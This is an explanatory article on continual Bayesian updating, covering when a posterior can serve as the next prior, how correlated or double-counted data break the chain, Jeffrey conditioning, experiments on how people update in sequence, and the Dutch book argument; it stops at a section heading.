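# Continual Bayesian updating: when each posterior can serve as the next prior

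## Bayes' rule applied again and again

Bayesian updating is a method for revising probabilities when data arrive. A learner, whether a person or a computer program, assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses. After an observation, it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the observation more likely, and Bayes' rule determines how much. Data usually arrive over time, as when a clinic treats another patient or a second laboratory repeats an experiment. Continual Bayesian updating applies the rule each time new data arrive, starting from the probabilities that the last update produced. Under certain assumptions, the learner reaches the same probabilities as it would by using all the data at once, so it can discard the old data. If those assumptions fail, it may become confident in a wrong conclusion.

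### A single update

Suppose a coin lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability θ. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a hypothesis. The prior, p(θ), is the learner's probability distribution over these hypotheses just before an update. The likelihood, p(x | θ), is the probability of the observed data x under a hypothesis, treated as a function of θ with x fixed. The likelihood is θ for one head, 1 − θ for one tail, and θ^h (1 − θ)^t for a particular sequence of h heads and t tails.

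Averaging the likelihood over the prior gives the marginal likelihood, p(x), which is also the probability that the learner would have put on seeing x beforehand. The posterior is the distribution over hypotheses just after the update, and Bayes' rule ties the four together:

p(θ | x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(x)

Since p(x) does not depend on θ, it only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians therefore often leave it out and write that the posterior is proportional to (∝) the prior times the likelihood.

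### The recursion

Suppose the learner has already seen n tosses, x₁ to xₙ, and now sees one more. One option is to start afresh: go back to the original prior, the distribution held before any data arrived, and multiply it by the likelihood of all n + 1 tosses. The other is chaining, which means using the last posterior as the prior and multiplying it by the likelihood of the new toss alone. Lauritzen (2008), in *Sequential Bayesian Updating*, shows in three lines that the two agree. The product rule of probability splits the likelihood of the whole sequence:

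p(x₁, …, xₙ₊₁ | θ) = p(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) × p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ, θ)

Multiply both sides by the original prior. On the left stands the calculation from scratch. On the right, the original prior times the likelihood of the first n tosses is the old posterior, up to a constant. So

new posterior ∝ old posterior × new likelihood

The general formula doesn't require the observations to be independent. But its likelihood for the new observation is conditioned on the earlier data, so a learner who has discarded them may be unable to compute it. This problem doesn't arise with the coin because its tosses are independent once θ is known (conditional independence), so the likelihood simplifies to p(xₙ₊₁ | θ).

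The British statistician Dennis Lindley wrote in *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000) that "today's posterior is tomorrow's prior." He meant this partly as a complaint that "prior" and "posterior" are poor names, because they only make sense relative to a particular batch of data. Harold Jeffreys had already developed the use of a posterior as the prior for future observations in his *Theory of Probability*, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) recounts.

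### Ten tosses in two batches

The arithmetic is easiest with a Beta prior. The density of Beta(a, b) on the interval from 0 to 1 is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat. Multiplying a Beta density by the likelihood θ^h (1 − θ)^t adds the counts h and t to the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + h, b + t).

Suppose a learner starts with a Beta(1,1) prior on a coin's probability of heads and sees 7 heads and 3 tails in ten tosses. Updating on all ten at once gives Beta(8,4). Updating in two batches gives the same result. If the first five tosses contain 4 heads and 1 tail, the learner moves to Beta(5,2), and the remaining 3 heads and 2 tails then lead to Beta(8,4). Swapping the batches changes the intermediate posterior to Beta(4,3) but leaves the final one the same. The marginal likelihoods also multiply. In the original order, the exact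 sequence of tosses in the first batch has probability 1/30 under Beta(1,1), and the sequence in the second has probability 1/44 under Beta(5,2). Their product, 1/1320, is the probability of the full ten-toss sequence under Beta(1,1).

In *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, Msaouel, Lee and Thall (2023) use the same numbers in a medical example. In a pilot study of a treatment for a rare kidney cancer, 7 of 10 patients respond, which updates a flat prior to Beta(8,4). A later study finds 20 responses among 50 patients. Using Beta(8,4) as the prior for the later study gives Beta(28,34), with a mean of 0.45, and so does updating the flat prior once on all 60 patients. An analyst who didn't know about the pilot would get Beta(21,31), with a mean of 0.40, and would then update to Beta(28,34) on learning of it.

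Msaouel and colleagues state that this calculation requires both studies to concern the same response probability, and they call it a strong assumption that the patients come at random from one population. The calculation does not test that assumption. In their example, the response rate fell from 70% to 40% between the studies, but someone given only Beta(28,34) could not detect the drop.

### Two hypotheses and a running total

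With just two rival hypotheses the recursion becomes addition. Write Bayes' rule once for H₁ and once for H₂, divide one by the other, and the marginal likelihood cancels. Taking logarithms then gives

log [P(H₁ | x) / P(H₂ | x)] = log [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] + log [p(x | H₁) / p(x | H₂)]

The ratio P(H₁)/P(H₂) is the odds on H₁. The last term is the weight of evidence, a name the statistician I. J. Good popularized. The idea of taking logarithms seems to go back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, according to *On the Peirce's "balancing reasons rule" failure* (2010).

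Under H₁ a coin has θ = 3/4, and under H₂ it is fair. A head multiplies the odds on H₁ by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and a tail multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. In decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm), each head adds 1.76 and each tail subtracts 3.01, so seven heads and three tails add about 3.3. If the odds start even, they end at 2.14 to 1, which is a probability of 0.68 that the coin is biased. The order of the tosses doesn't matter because the decibans have the same sum in any order.

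Turing does the same sum in his wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (modern edition, 2015) to find the odds that a man died of heart failure. The prior odds are 1 to 4, or −6 decibans. The evidence in favour is that he died in bed (4.3 decibans), his father died of heart failure (3.8), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (10). Adding these to the prior gives 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16 to 1 in favour.

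Turing can simply add the three numbers because he assumes that the facts are independent both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. Weights of dependent facts can still be added, but each new weight must be calculated given the facts already counted. As *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) sets out, the weight of two facts together is the weight of the first plus the weight of the second given the first. If doctors had been moving the sons of heart patients downstairs as a precaution, Turing's last two facts would overlap, and adding their separate weights would count part of the evidence twice.

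### Zero is permanent

A hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero. Bayes' rule multiplies P(H) by p(x | H)/p(x), so if P(H) = 0, the posterior is also 0 for any data x to which the learner gave positive probability. That posterior is the next prior, so the same holds at every later step. A hypothesis with probability one also stays at one, because all the alternatives have probability zero.

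A probability can be zero from the start. A learner whose prior covers only values of θ from 0 to 1/2 will never believe that the coin favours heads, even after a thousand heads. Data can also reduce a probability to zero. Suppose someone picks at random from two fair coins and one with heads on both sides. After three heads, the probability of the two-headed coin has risen from 1/3 to 0.8. One tail reduces it to zero, and if that tail was a misread head, no later run of heads will raise it again. Including the possibility of misreading in the likelihood prevents this, because a reported tail is then very improbable under the two-headed coin but not impossible.

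Lindley calls the general precaution Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. In Lindley's version, only logical consequences of what the learner already knows should get probability one.

A continuous prior also gives every single value of θ probability zero. Under Beta(1,1), for example, the hypothesis that θ is exactly 1/2 has probability zero, so no number of tosses can make "the coin is exactly fair" probable. A learner who wants to take that hypothesis seriously has to give it positive probability in the initial prior.

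### The expected next probability

However the next toss comes out, the learner's probability for a hypothesis will usually move. Averaged over the outcomes, using the learner's own probabilities for them, it does not. To prove this, multiply the posterior for each possible outcome x by the marginal likelihood of x and add up:

Σ p(x) P(H | x) = Σ P(H) p(x | H) = P(H) Σ p(x | H) = P(H)

The middle step is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by p(x), and the last step holds because the probabilities of all possible outcomes under H sum to one. Probabilists call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale, so this result is the martingale property of Bayesian beliefs.

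At Beta(8,4), the learner's probability that the next toss is a head is the mean, 2/3. The hypothesis H that the coin favours heads, θ > 1/2, has probability 0.887. A head would lead to Beta(9,4) and raise the probability of H to 0.927; a tail would lead to Beta(8,5) and lower it to 0.806. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 2/3 × 0.927 + 1/3 × 0.806 = 0.887, which equals the current probability. A head is twice as likely as a tail and would move the probability of H half as far, in the opposite direction.

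Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues (2025), in *The Principle of Redundant Reflection*, work through a case where half the prior goes to a fair coin, θ = 1/2 exactly, and half to a flat distribution over θ. Five heads in a row raise the probability of the flat alternative from 0.5 to 0.84. Its expected value after a sixth toss is still 0.84, even though another head is likely, at 0.80, because a head would raise the probability only to 0.90 while a tail would lower it to 0.60. The expected value is the same however many tosses ahead the learner looks. Metodiev and colleagues also argue that this property singles out Bayes' rule among ways of updating. Their theorem assumes Bayes' rule for updating on events in general, as they acknowledge, so it is better read as a consistency result than as an independent argument for the rule.

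Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a practical consequence of Bayes' rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. In those trials, a wicked life counted as proof that the accused was a witch, and so did a virtuous one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. This reasoning violates Bayes' rule, because if a wicked life raises the probability of guilt, a virtuous life must lower it.

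The martingale property concerns the learner's own expectations. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads nine times in ten expects the learner's probability to rise from 0.887 to about 0.915 on the next toss. The property rules out drift that the learner can foresee, but the probability can still drift steadily towards the truth or away from it.

### Two measures of distance

To say how fast such a drift goes, and how far apart two distributions are, the theory uses two quantities. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-likelihood advantage per observation of the true distribution p over a given hypothesis q:

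KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

If the true coin has θ = 3/4 and the hypothesis is a fair coin, the KL divergence is 0.75 × log 1.5 + 0.25 × log 0.5 = 0.131 in natural logarithms, or 0.57 decibans in Turing's units. In the comparison of the two coins above, the log odds on the biased coin therefore grow by 0.57 decibans per toss on average if it is the true one. Long-run convergence depends on these gains accumulating. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not symmetric. With a fair coin as the truth and θ = 3/4 as the hypothesis, it is 0.144. If the hypothesis rules out something that can happen, as the two-headed coin rules out tails, the divergence is infinite.

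Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For a single toss of the same two coins, it is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. For two tosses, the largest difference is for two heads, 0.5625 − 0.25 = 0.3125. KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of tosses, so it doubles from one toss to two, whereas total variation distance can never exceed 1. Total variation distance can also compare beliefs. If one learner gives the biased coin a probability of 0.68 and another still gives it 0.5, their beliefs are 0.18 apart.

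### Where the recursion can fail

The algebra is exact, but its inputs may not be. A learner may pass on only an approximation of each posterior. *ab posteriori ad priori* reports that repeated runs of BEHR, an astronomy program, gave answers that depended on the order of the datasets because of such approximations. The world may also change between observations, so that old data no longer describe its current state. Every hypothesis may be false, and *Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study* (2025) holds that a correctly specified model is rarely plausible in practice. The learner may also count the same data twice or discard past information on which the new likelihood depends.

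## When the latest posterior can stand in for all past data

As Lauritzen's derivation showed, chaining is always valid if the learner conditions the new likelihood on the past data as well as on the hypothesis. A learner who keeps only the last posterior cannot do that. Write D₁ for the old data and D₂ for the new. Discarding D₁ means using p(D₂ | θ) in place of p(D₂ | D₁, θ), which gives the right posterior if the two are equal for every θ. In other words, the new data must be independent of the old given the hypothesis. (If they differ by a factor that is the same for every θ, that does no harm either, since normalising removes it.)

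Coin tosses that are independent given θ still depend on each other for someone who doesn't know θ. After 7 heads and 3 tails, that person's probability of another head has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who knew that θ was 0.6 would give the next head a probability of 0.6 after any run of results. The old tosses help to predict the next one only through the information they give about θ, which the posterior already contains.

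Sometimes a learner can discard most of the past data but not all of it. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow depends on whether it rains today, and the learner is estimating the chance of rain after a wet day and the chance after a dry day. Calculating the likelihood of tomorrow's weather then requires today's weather but nothing earlier, so the learner has to keep today's weather along with the posterior.

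### Exchangeability

Nobody observes θ, so a learner needs some reason to expect that observations are independent given it. Bruno de Finetti found one that refers only to observable events. A sequence is exchangeable for a learner who assigns the same probability to every reordering of it. By de Finetti's theorem, if an infinite sequence of heads and tails is exchangeable, the learner's probabilities match those for tosses of a coin with an unknown θ: the probability of any particular sequence of h heads and t tails is the average of θ^h (1 − θ)^t over some prior. So a learner who thinks order is irrelevant, however long the sequence runs, is already reasoning as if the tosses were conditionally independent.

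For example, suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and after each draw the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The draws red, red, black have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and so do the other two orders of two reds and one black. The procedure uses no fixed θ, but its draws have exactly the same probabilities as coin tosses under a Beta(1,1) prior on θ, so a learner can predict them by updating that prior in the usual way.

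The theorem requires a sequence that could continue indefinitely. Two draws without replacement from an urn with one red and one black ball are exchangeable, because both orders have probability 1/2. But the second ball always has the opposite colour to the first, and no prior over θ produces that.

Exchangeability is a judgement about the world, and it may be wrong. In the kidney cancer example of Msaouel and colleagues, it justifies pooling the 10 pilot patients with the 50 later ones. If a coin wears down with use, the date of a toss matters, and the hypotheses have to describe a changing quantity. Daily weather isn't exchangeable either, since wet days come in runs. In 1980, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved a version of the theorem for such cases, in which the learner's probabilities depend on the starting state and on how often each state follows each other state.

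### Order independence and prior sufficiency

When order is irrelevant, shuffling the data tests a chain of updates for order independence, which means that the same data lead to the same final belief in any order. But chaining also relies on prior sufficiency, which means that the last posterior must contain everything in the past data that matters for the next update.

Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, illustrates the difference with a manager judging whether workers have high or low ability. Two new hires arrive with identical references. One does well on a first task and badly on the next, and the other does the reverse. Order independence requires the manager to end with the same belief about both. Now suppose the manager gives a new hire and an employee who has been there a year the same probability of high ability, and both then do a task well. Prior sufficiency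 requires the manager's belief to change by the same amount for both.

In this example, a single probability specifies the whole posterior because there are only two ability types, but a posterior over a coin's bias generally takes more than one number to describe. Beta(2,1) and Beta(20,10) both give a 2/3 probability that the next toss is a head, but one more head raises that probability to 0.75 under Beta(2,1) and only to 0.68 under Beta(20,10). Prior sufficiency applies to the full distribution, so a learner who stores only the mean will update incorrectly even when the data are conditionally independent.

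Either property can hold without the other. Suppose someone halves the current log odds before adding each new weight of evidence. The next belief depends only on the current belief and the new observation, so this rule satisfies prior sufficiency. But the order of the evidence changes the result. Starting from even odds, weights of +1, +1 and −1 give final log odds of −0.25 in that order and 1.25 if the −1 comes first. Bayes' rule gives +1 in either order. The opposite failure, where order makes no difference but the last posterior is not enough, is harder to notice because shuffling the data does not reveal it.

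### Counting one error a hundred times

Suppose a learner weighs an object n times on the same scale. Each reading is the true weight θ plus an error with variance 1, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.8. This happens if poor calibration contributes a shared error with variance 0.8 and each weighing adds its own error with variance 0.2. With a flat prior on θ, the posterior variance is

(1 + 0.8(n − 1))/n = 0.8 + 0.2/n

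Averaging reduces the separate errors but not the shared one. A learner who treats the readings as independent given θ will multiply n separate likelihoods (a factorised update) and report a variance of 1/n. At n = 100 the true posterior variance is 0.802, but the factorised one is 0.01. The learner's 95% interval extends 0.2 on either side of the average when it should extend about 1.76, and it would contain the true weight only 17% of the time. The hundred readings are worth about 1.25 independent ones. Yet the factorised posterior does not depend on the order in which the readings arrive.

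To chain updates correctly, the learner has to condition each new reading on the old ones. Given θ and the first reading x₁, the second reading has mean θ + 0.8(x₁ − θ) = 0.2θ + 0.8x₁ and variance 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A one-unit change in θ moves the predicted second reading by only 0.2. The second reading therefore adds 0.2²/0.36 = 1/9 to the precision (one over the variance), whereas an independent reading would add 1. The precision rises from 1 to 10/9 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.9, which agrees with the formula at n = 2.

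The learner can also repair the chain by using hypotheses that cover both the true weight and the shared error. The readings are then independent given the hypothesis, so the joint posterior can replace all the old readings. Because the readings are exchangeable, a general version of de Finetti's theorem guarantees that they are independent given some θ, though it may not be the θ the learner set out to estimate. Here, that θ is the true weight plus the shared error, which is what the scale would show on average.

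Entering the same data twice is the extreme case, with a correlation of 1. If a learner counts the ten tosses from the earlier example twice, the posterior moves from Beta(8,4) to Beta(15,7), and the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 0.887 to 0.961 with no new evidence. Given the first copy, the second has probability 1 under every θ, so a correct update leaves the posterior at Beta(8,4).

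### A test on simulated collisions

Physicists study the quark–gluon plasma, a hot state of matter, by colliding heavy nuclei and fitting models to the debris. They often use the posterior from one set of measurements as the prior for the next, but measurements from the same detector or from overlapping collisions may share errors. In *Sequential Bayesian inference with correlated heavy-ion datasets*, Du (2026) built a small model to test how shared errors affect the results. It has four parameters: an overall scale, a measure of how lopsided the collision zone is, and two parameters for how strongly the measurements respond to these. The model predicts three particle yields and three values of elliptic flow, the uneven spread of particles around the beam.

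Du generated artificial data from known parameter values and varied the strength of the correlation between the yield errors and the flow errors from 0 to 0.7. For each strength, Du compared a joint analysis of all six numbers with two kinds of chaining that both started from the posterior given the yields. The factorised update multiplied this posterior by the likelihood of the flow data alone, and the conditional update multiplied it by the likelihood of the flow data given the yields.

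With no correlation, all three methods agreed. As the correlation grew, the KL divergence between the factorised posterior and the joint one increased steadily, with no threshold below which the correlation was harmless. The conditional update matched the joint analysis throughout. As with the scale, the factorised update was wrong even though it gave the same answer whichever dataset came first. The conditional update was also order-independent.

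Conditional and joint analysis agreed, as the product rule guarantees. The size of the factorised update's error is specific to this one artificial model, in which Du drew a single set of noisy data for each correlation strength. The error was mild for the parameters that govern the yields and large for the two that govern the flow. The flow data carried more information about those two once the yields were known than they did alone, so the factorised update undercounted part of the evidence.

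Suppose a learner uses the scale to weigh a standard of known weight and then the object. The first reading gives information about the shared error, so the variance of the error in the object's reading falls from 1 to 0.36. A learner who ignores the correlation still reports a variance of 1 and is less confident than the evidence allows. In general, correlated errors can make a learner who uses a factorised update too confident or too cautious, depending on how each dataset depends on the parameters.

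Du notes that the old posterior alone is generally not enough for conditional updating, which uses the gap between the old measurements and the model's predictions for them. The analyst also needs those measurements, the predictions and the covariance between the datasets. If the covariance is unknown, the analyst can try several plausible values to see how sensitive the answer is, but this won't show which answer is right. Du also warns about a less obvious kind of double counting, which can happen when physicists improve their simulations and the likelihood of the old measurements changes. They should replace the old likelihood with the new one, because multiplying the old posterior by the new likelihood would count the same measurements twice.

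### Uncertain evidence

Conditioning applies when the learner becomes certain of some evidence. Someone who glimpses a toss in bad light may come away only 80% sure that it was a head. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such experiences, which Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, states with care. Take a partition E₁, …, Eₙ, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. Experience gives its members new probabilities e₁, …, eₙ and does nothing else. The new probability of any proposition A should then be

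P_new(A) = e₁ P(A | E₁) + … + eₙ P(A | Eₙ)

The two coins from before, one fair and one with θ = 3/4, start at even odds. A definite head would raise the probability of the biased coin to 0.6, and a definite tail would lower it to 0.33. The glimpse gives heads a probability of 0.8, so the probability of the biased coin becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.55. When the new probability of either outcome is 1, Jeffrey's rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

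Under Jeffrey's rule, the order of updates can matter. If one experience sets the probability of E to 0.8 and a later one sets it to 0.3, the learner ends at 0.3, rather than the 0.8 that the reverse order would give. *Learning with Confidence* (2025) describes the prior belief about E as destroyed. In an example in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022), the later evidence also overwrites the earlier.

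Inputs in the form of likelihood ratios don't have this problem. Suppose one experience multiplies the odds on E by 4 and another multiplies them by 3/7. Starting from even odds, the first alone would give E a probability of 0.8, and the second alone would give it 0.3. Together they give odds of 12/7, a probability of 0.63, in either order. This method is called virtual evidence and goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

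Shifts on two different partitions can also interfere with each other. In a version of an example of Jeffrey's, a detective has four suspects, Ann, Beth, Carl and Dan, whose probabilities of guilt are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Ann and Beth are the women, and Ann and Dan are left-handed. One witness leads the detective to assign probability 1/2 to the culprit being a woman, and another leads the detective to assign 1/2 to the culprit being left-handed. If the detective updates on sex first, the final probabilities are 0.489 for a woman and 0.5 for a left-hander. Updating on handedness first changes nothing, because the left-handers already have a total probability of 0.5, and the final probabilities are then 0.5 for a woman and 0.452 for a left-hander. Diaconis and Sandy Zabell proved in 1982 that two such shifts commute exactly when neither changes the other partition's probabilities.

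### What counts as the same evidence

Wagner (2022), in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's "Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability"*, rejects the assumption that makes this seem troubling, which is that the detective receives the same evidence in both orders. The new probability of a left-hander reflects all the evidence so far, including whatever the detective knew before the witness spoke. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had already made this point to Jeffrey in letters in the late 1950s.

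In the example, the evidence about sex lowers the probability of a left-hander to 0.452. Raising it back to 0.5 multiplies the odds by 23/19, or 1.21, which is weak evidence. When the evidence about handedness comes first, the probability is already 0.5, so setting it to 0.5 multiplies the odds by 1, which is no evidence at all. If the detective instead applies the factor of 1.21 for handedness first and then the factor of 7/3 for sex, the final probabilities are 0.489 and 0.5, the same as in the original order.

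The ratio of new odds to old is called a Bayes factor. Under ordinary conditioning it equals the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is the weight of evidence. In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field rewrote Jeffrey's rule so that each update multiplies the probability of every Eᵢ by a positive number and then normalises. Wagner shows that Field's numbers are geometric means of Bayes factors. Because multiplication commutes, applying the same Bayes factors in any order gives the same final beliefs. Wagner had already argued in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) that this removes the worry about order, and had proved that equal Bayes factors are sufficient for the updates to commute and, under certain regularity conditions, necessary.

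Ratios of probabilities do not work in place of ratios of odds. Jeffrey tried them, but in the example of the suspects, applying them in reverse produces an intermediate set of "probabilities" that add up to 441/437 rather than 1. A probability above 1/2 cannot be doubled, whereas any odds can.

Field also took his numbers to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeated exposure to one stimulus would then drive the probability towards certainty. If a glimpse in bad light multiplies the odds on a head by 4, five glimpses of the same coin would turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. The objection to Field's interpretation is sound, and the problem is the same as with the scale, since repeated looks in the same light share most of their error. Wagner keeps Field's mathematics but takes a Bayes factor to measure what the learner has learned, so another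 look that teaches nothing new has a factor of 1.

Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, also denies that the order effect is a defect. According to Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, Lange argues that reversing the order of the new probabilities does not reverse the order of the experiences behind them. An experience that lowers someone's probability from 0.8 to 0.3 is different from one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3.

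This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also shows how little Jeffrey's rule does by itself. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) explains the order effect by saying that soft evidence has meaning only relative to the learner's current belief. So the learner must combine the new experience with the old evidence about E before applying the rule, which is much of what we would want an updating rule to do. The same difficulty arises when people share conclusions. Suppose a laboratory reports a probability of 0.8 for some hypothesis. Its data multiplied the odds by 4 if it started from 0.5, but by only about 1.7 if it started from 0.7. A colleague who wants to combine the laboratory's evidence with other evidence needs this multiplier, the Bayes factor, and can't work it out from the reported probability alone.

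Overwriting is sometimes right. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests that Jeffrey's rule is suited to correcting a belief and Pearl's method to improving one. If the laboratory has already taken all of the colleague's evidence into account, the colleague should adopt the laboratory's 0.8. The paper also suggests that order effects may be an advantage in a model of human thinking, because people are sensitive to the order in which they receive evidence.

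### How people update in sequence

Sarnoff tested whether people's belief updates satisfy order independence and prior sufficiency. Participants saw two decks of ten cards, deck A with mostly blue cards and deck B with mostly orange ones. A wheel spin selected one deck. The participant then drew four cards from it, one at a time and with replacement, and reported the probability of each deck after every card. In the two main treatments, the two decks were equally likely to be selected, and each drawn card had its deck's majority colour with probability 0.6 in one treatment and 0.8 in the other. Each participant completed five such sequences for pay. The screen kept the drawn cards in view but did not show earlier reports.

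The same people then did one-shot tasks. Each task stated a prior, such as 0.65, and asked for the probability of each deck after a single blue card and after a single orange card. The priors ran from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, plus 2/3. Sarnoff could therefore match almost every step of a sequence with a one-shot answer in which the same person started from the same probability and saw the same colour. Under prior sufficiency, the two answers should agree even if the person updates poorly.

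Each treatment had 60 participants from the online platform Prolific. Sarnoff excluded those who made mistakes, such as updating in the wrong direction, in at least half of their decisions. This left 47 people in the 0.6 treatment and 48 in the 0.8 treatment.

The sequential reports were accurate on average. Three blue cards and one orange card should give deck A a probability of 0.69 in the 0.6 treatment, and the average report was 0.687. Most participants also treated the order of the cards as irrelevant. Clustering the reports put 14 of the 47 participants in the 0.6 treatment, and 11 of the 48 in the 0.8 treatment, in an order-dependent group. When the orange card came last, this minority's reports for deck A were lower than when it came second or third, by 38 percentage points in the 0.6 treatment and 57 in the 0.8 treatment. They often favoured deck B even though three of the four cards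 were blue. This overreaction disappeared if a blue card followed the orange one.

Prior sufficiency failed in both groups. Among the order-independent majority in the 0.6 treatment, the fourth report in a sequence was higher than the matched one-shot answer by 4 points when the orange card came second, 10 points when it came third and 13 points when it came last, though the 4-point gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the 0.8 treatment, the average gap across all participants after four cards was 14 points when the last card was blue and 16 when it was orange. The order-dependent minority in the 0.6 treatment reported 19 points less than in the matched one-shot task when the orange card came last, and 13 points more when a blue card followed the orange one. Their overreaction to an orange card therefore came from seeing it in a sequence, since they reacted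 less strongly to one in the one-shot task with the same prior.

The one-shot answers were also slightly off. Across all participants in the 0.6 treatment, the average report after three cards, one of them orange and drawn second or third, was about 0.58. One more blue card should raise that to roughly 0.68. The one-shot answers averaged about 0.65, which was a slightly smaller update than it should have been, and the sequential reports averaged about 0.72, which was too large an update.

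People might treat a prior on a wheel differently from a belief of their own, so Sarnoff ran another comparison in which both groups saw a sequence of cards. One group started with a stated prior of 0.6 for deck A, the belief someone starting from even odds should hold after one blue card, and then saw the remaining three cards. Sarnoff compared them with participants who had seen the first blue card and reported exactly 0.6. By the end, those who had seen the first card were 4 to 9 points more confident in deck A, depending on the order of the cards.

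Sarnoff attributes this to people judging the cards as a whole. Two blue cards are equivalent to three blue cards and one orange, because the orange card cancels a blue one. Yet the majority, whose reports did not depend on card order, reported 7 points more for deck A after the four cards than after the two. Differences in their previous reports did not explain this, since 4 to 10 points remained after Sarnoff subtracted the matched one-shot answers. When the colours were balanced, nearly everyone reported 0.5. People seem to cancel opposing cards correctly when the colours balance, but otherwise treat a longer record as stronger support for the leading deck.

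Sarnoff calls this evidence suggestive, and one result does not fit the idea that people pool all the cards. If they did, the difference between drawing the first card and receiving it as a stated prior should shrink as more cards arrive, but it grew. The screen may also have affected the results, because it showed the cards but not the last report, which made working from the whole record easier than chaining. The experiment does not show what people do when they can see only their last answer.

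The results don't fit well with the standard economic model of belief updating, which David Grether introduced in 1980. The model gives the prior log odds one weight and the new evidence another, so beliefs that follow it always satisfy prior sufficiency. When Sarnoff fitted it to the 0.6 treatment, it understated how often people gave the most common answer by at least 10 points in 11 of the 12 sequences. Adding a separate weight for conflicting cards helped only a little. Most experiments on belief updating use one-shot tasks. Sarnoff's participants would have looked too cautious in those tasks and too bold in sequences, even with the same cards and starting beliefs.

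## Why condition at every step, and when to return to the original prior

Sarnoff's participants departed from Bayes' rule, but that is a mistake only if there is a good reason to follow the rule. The laws of probability govern the probabilities a learner holds at one time. They fix the value of P(H | E), but they don't require the learner to adopt that value as the new probability of H after learning E. Adopting it is conditioning, which most philosophers call conditionalization. The two main arguments for conditioning, one about bets and one about accuracy, both concern a single update. They don't settle what a learner should do after a mistake or a memory lapse.

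### The betting argument

The philosopher David Lewis devised the betting argument, which Paul Teller published in 1973 and credited to Lewis. It is a Dutch book argument, where a Dutch book is a set of bets that someone finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money however things turn out. Applied to conditioning, the template for such arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* has three premises. First, a learner who gives H a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 0.6, a ticket that pays 1 if H is true. Second, a learner who is willing to bet this way but plans to do anything other than condition will accept a Dutch book. Third, nobody should be open to a Dutch book.

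The premise about accepting a Dutch book is a theorem, which a small example illustrates. Suppose P(E) = 0.5 and P(H | E) = 0.6, but the learner plans to give H a probability of only 0.5 after learning E. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells the learner two tickets. The first costs 0.6 and pays 1 if H is true, with a refund if E is false. The second costs 0.05 and pays 0.10 if E is true. If E is true, the bookmaker buys back the first ticket for 0.5, which the learner now considers a fair price. The learner loses 0.05 whether or not E is true.

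| Learner's gain or loss | E and H | E but not H | Not E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on H, bought at 0.6 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Ticket on E, bought at 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Ticket on H, sold at 0.5 | −0.50 | +0.50 | no bet |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The learner buys at 0.6 and sells at 0.5, which costs 0.1 if E is true, and the ticket on E turns this into a smaller loss in every case. In general, the sure loss per unit stake is P(E) times the gap between P(H | E) and the planned posterior. If the planned posterior is too high instead of too low, the bookmaker reverses the bets. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives a similar example in which someone sells a bet for 50 cents, buys one back for 60, pays 2 cents for a chance of winning 10, and ends up 2 cents poorer in every case.

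Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that learners who condition are not open to Dutch books. Without this result, the argument would give little reason to condition. Every bet that such a learner accepts after learning E has an expected value of at least zero under P(· | E). Averaged over everything the learner might have learned, the earlier and later bets together therefore have an expected value of at least zero under the prior, so they cannot lose money in every case.

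The premise about prices is open to doubt because, as the encyclopedia notes, someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a bet at a good price. The encyclopedia also notes that a risk of losing money looks like a practical reason for a belief, when the question is what the evidence supports. One answer is that the loss only reveals an inconsistency. The learner in the example values the same ticket, on the same condition, at both 0.6 and 0.5, which is inconsistent even if there are no bookmakers.

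### What the bookmaker has to know

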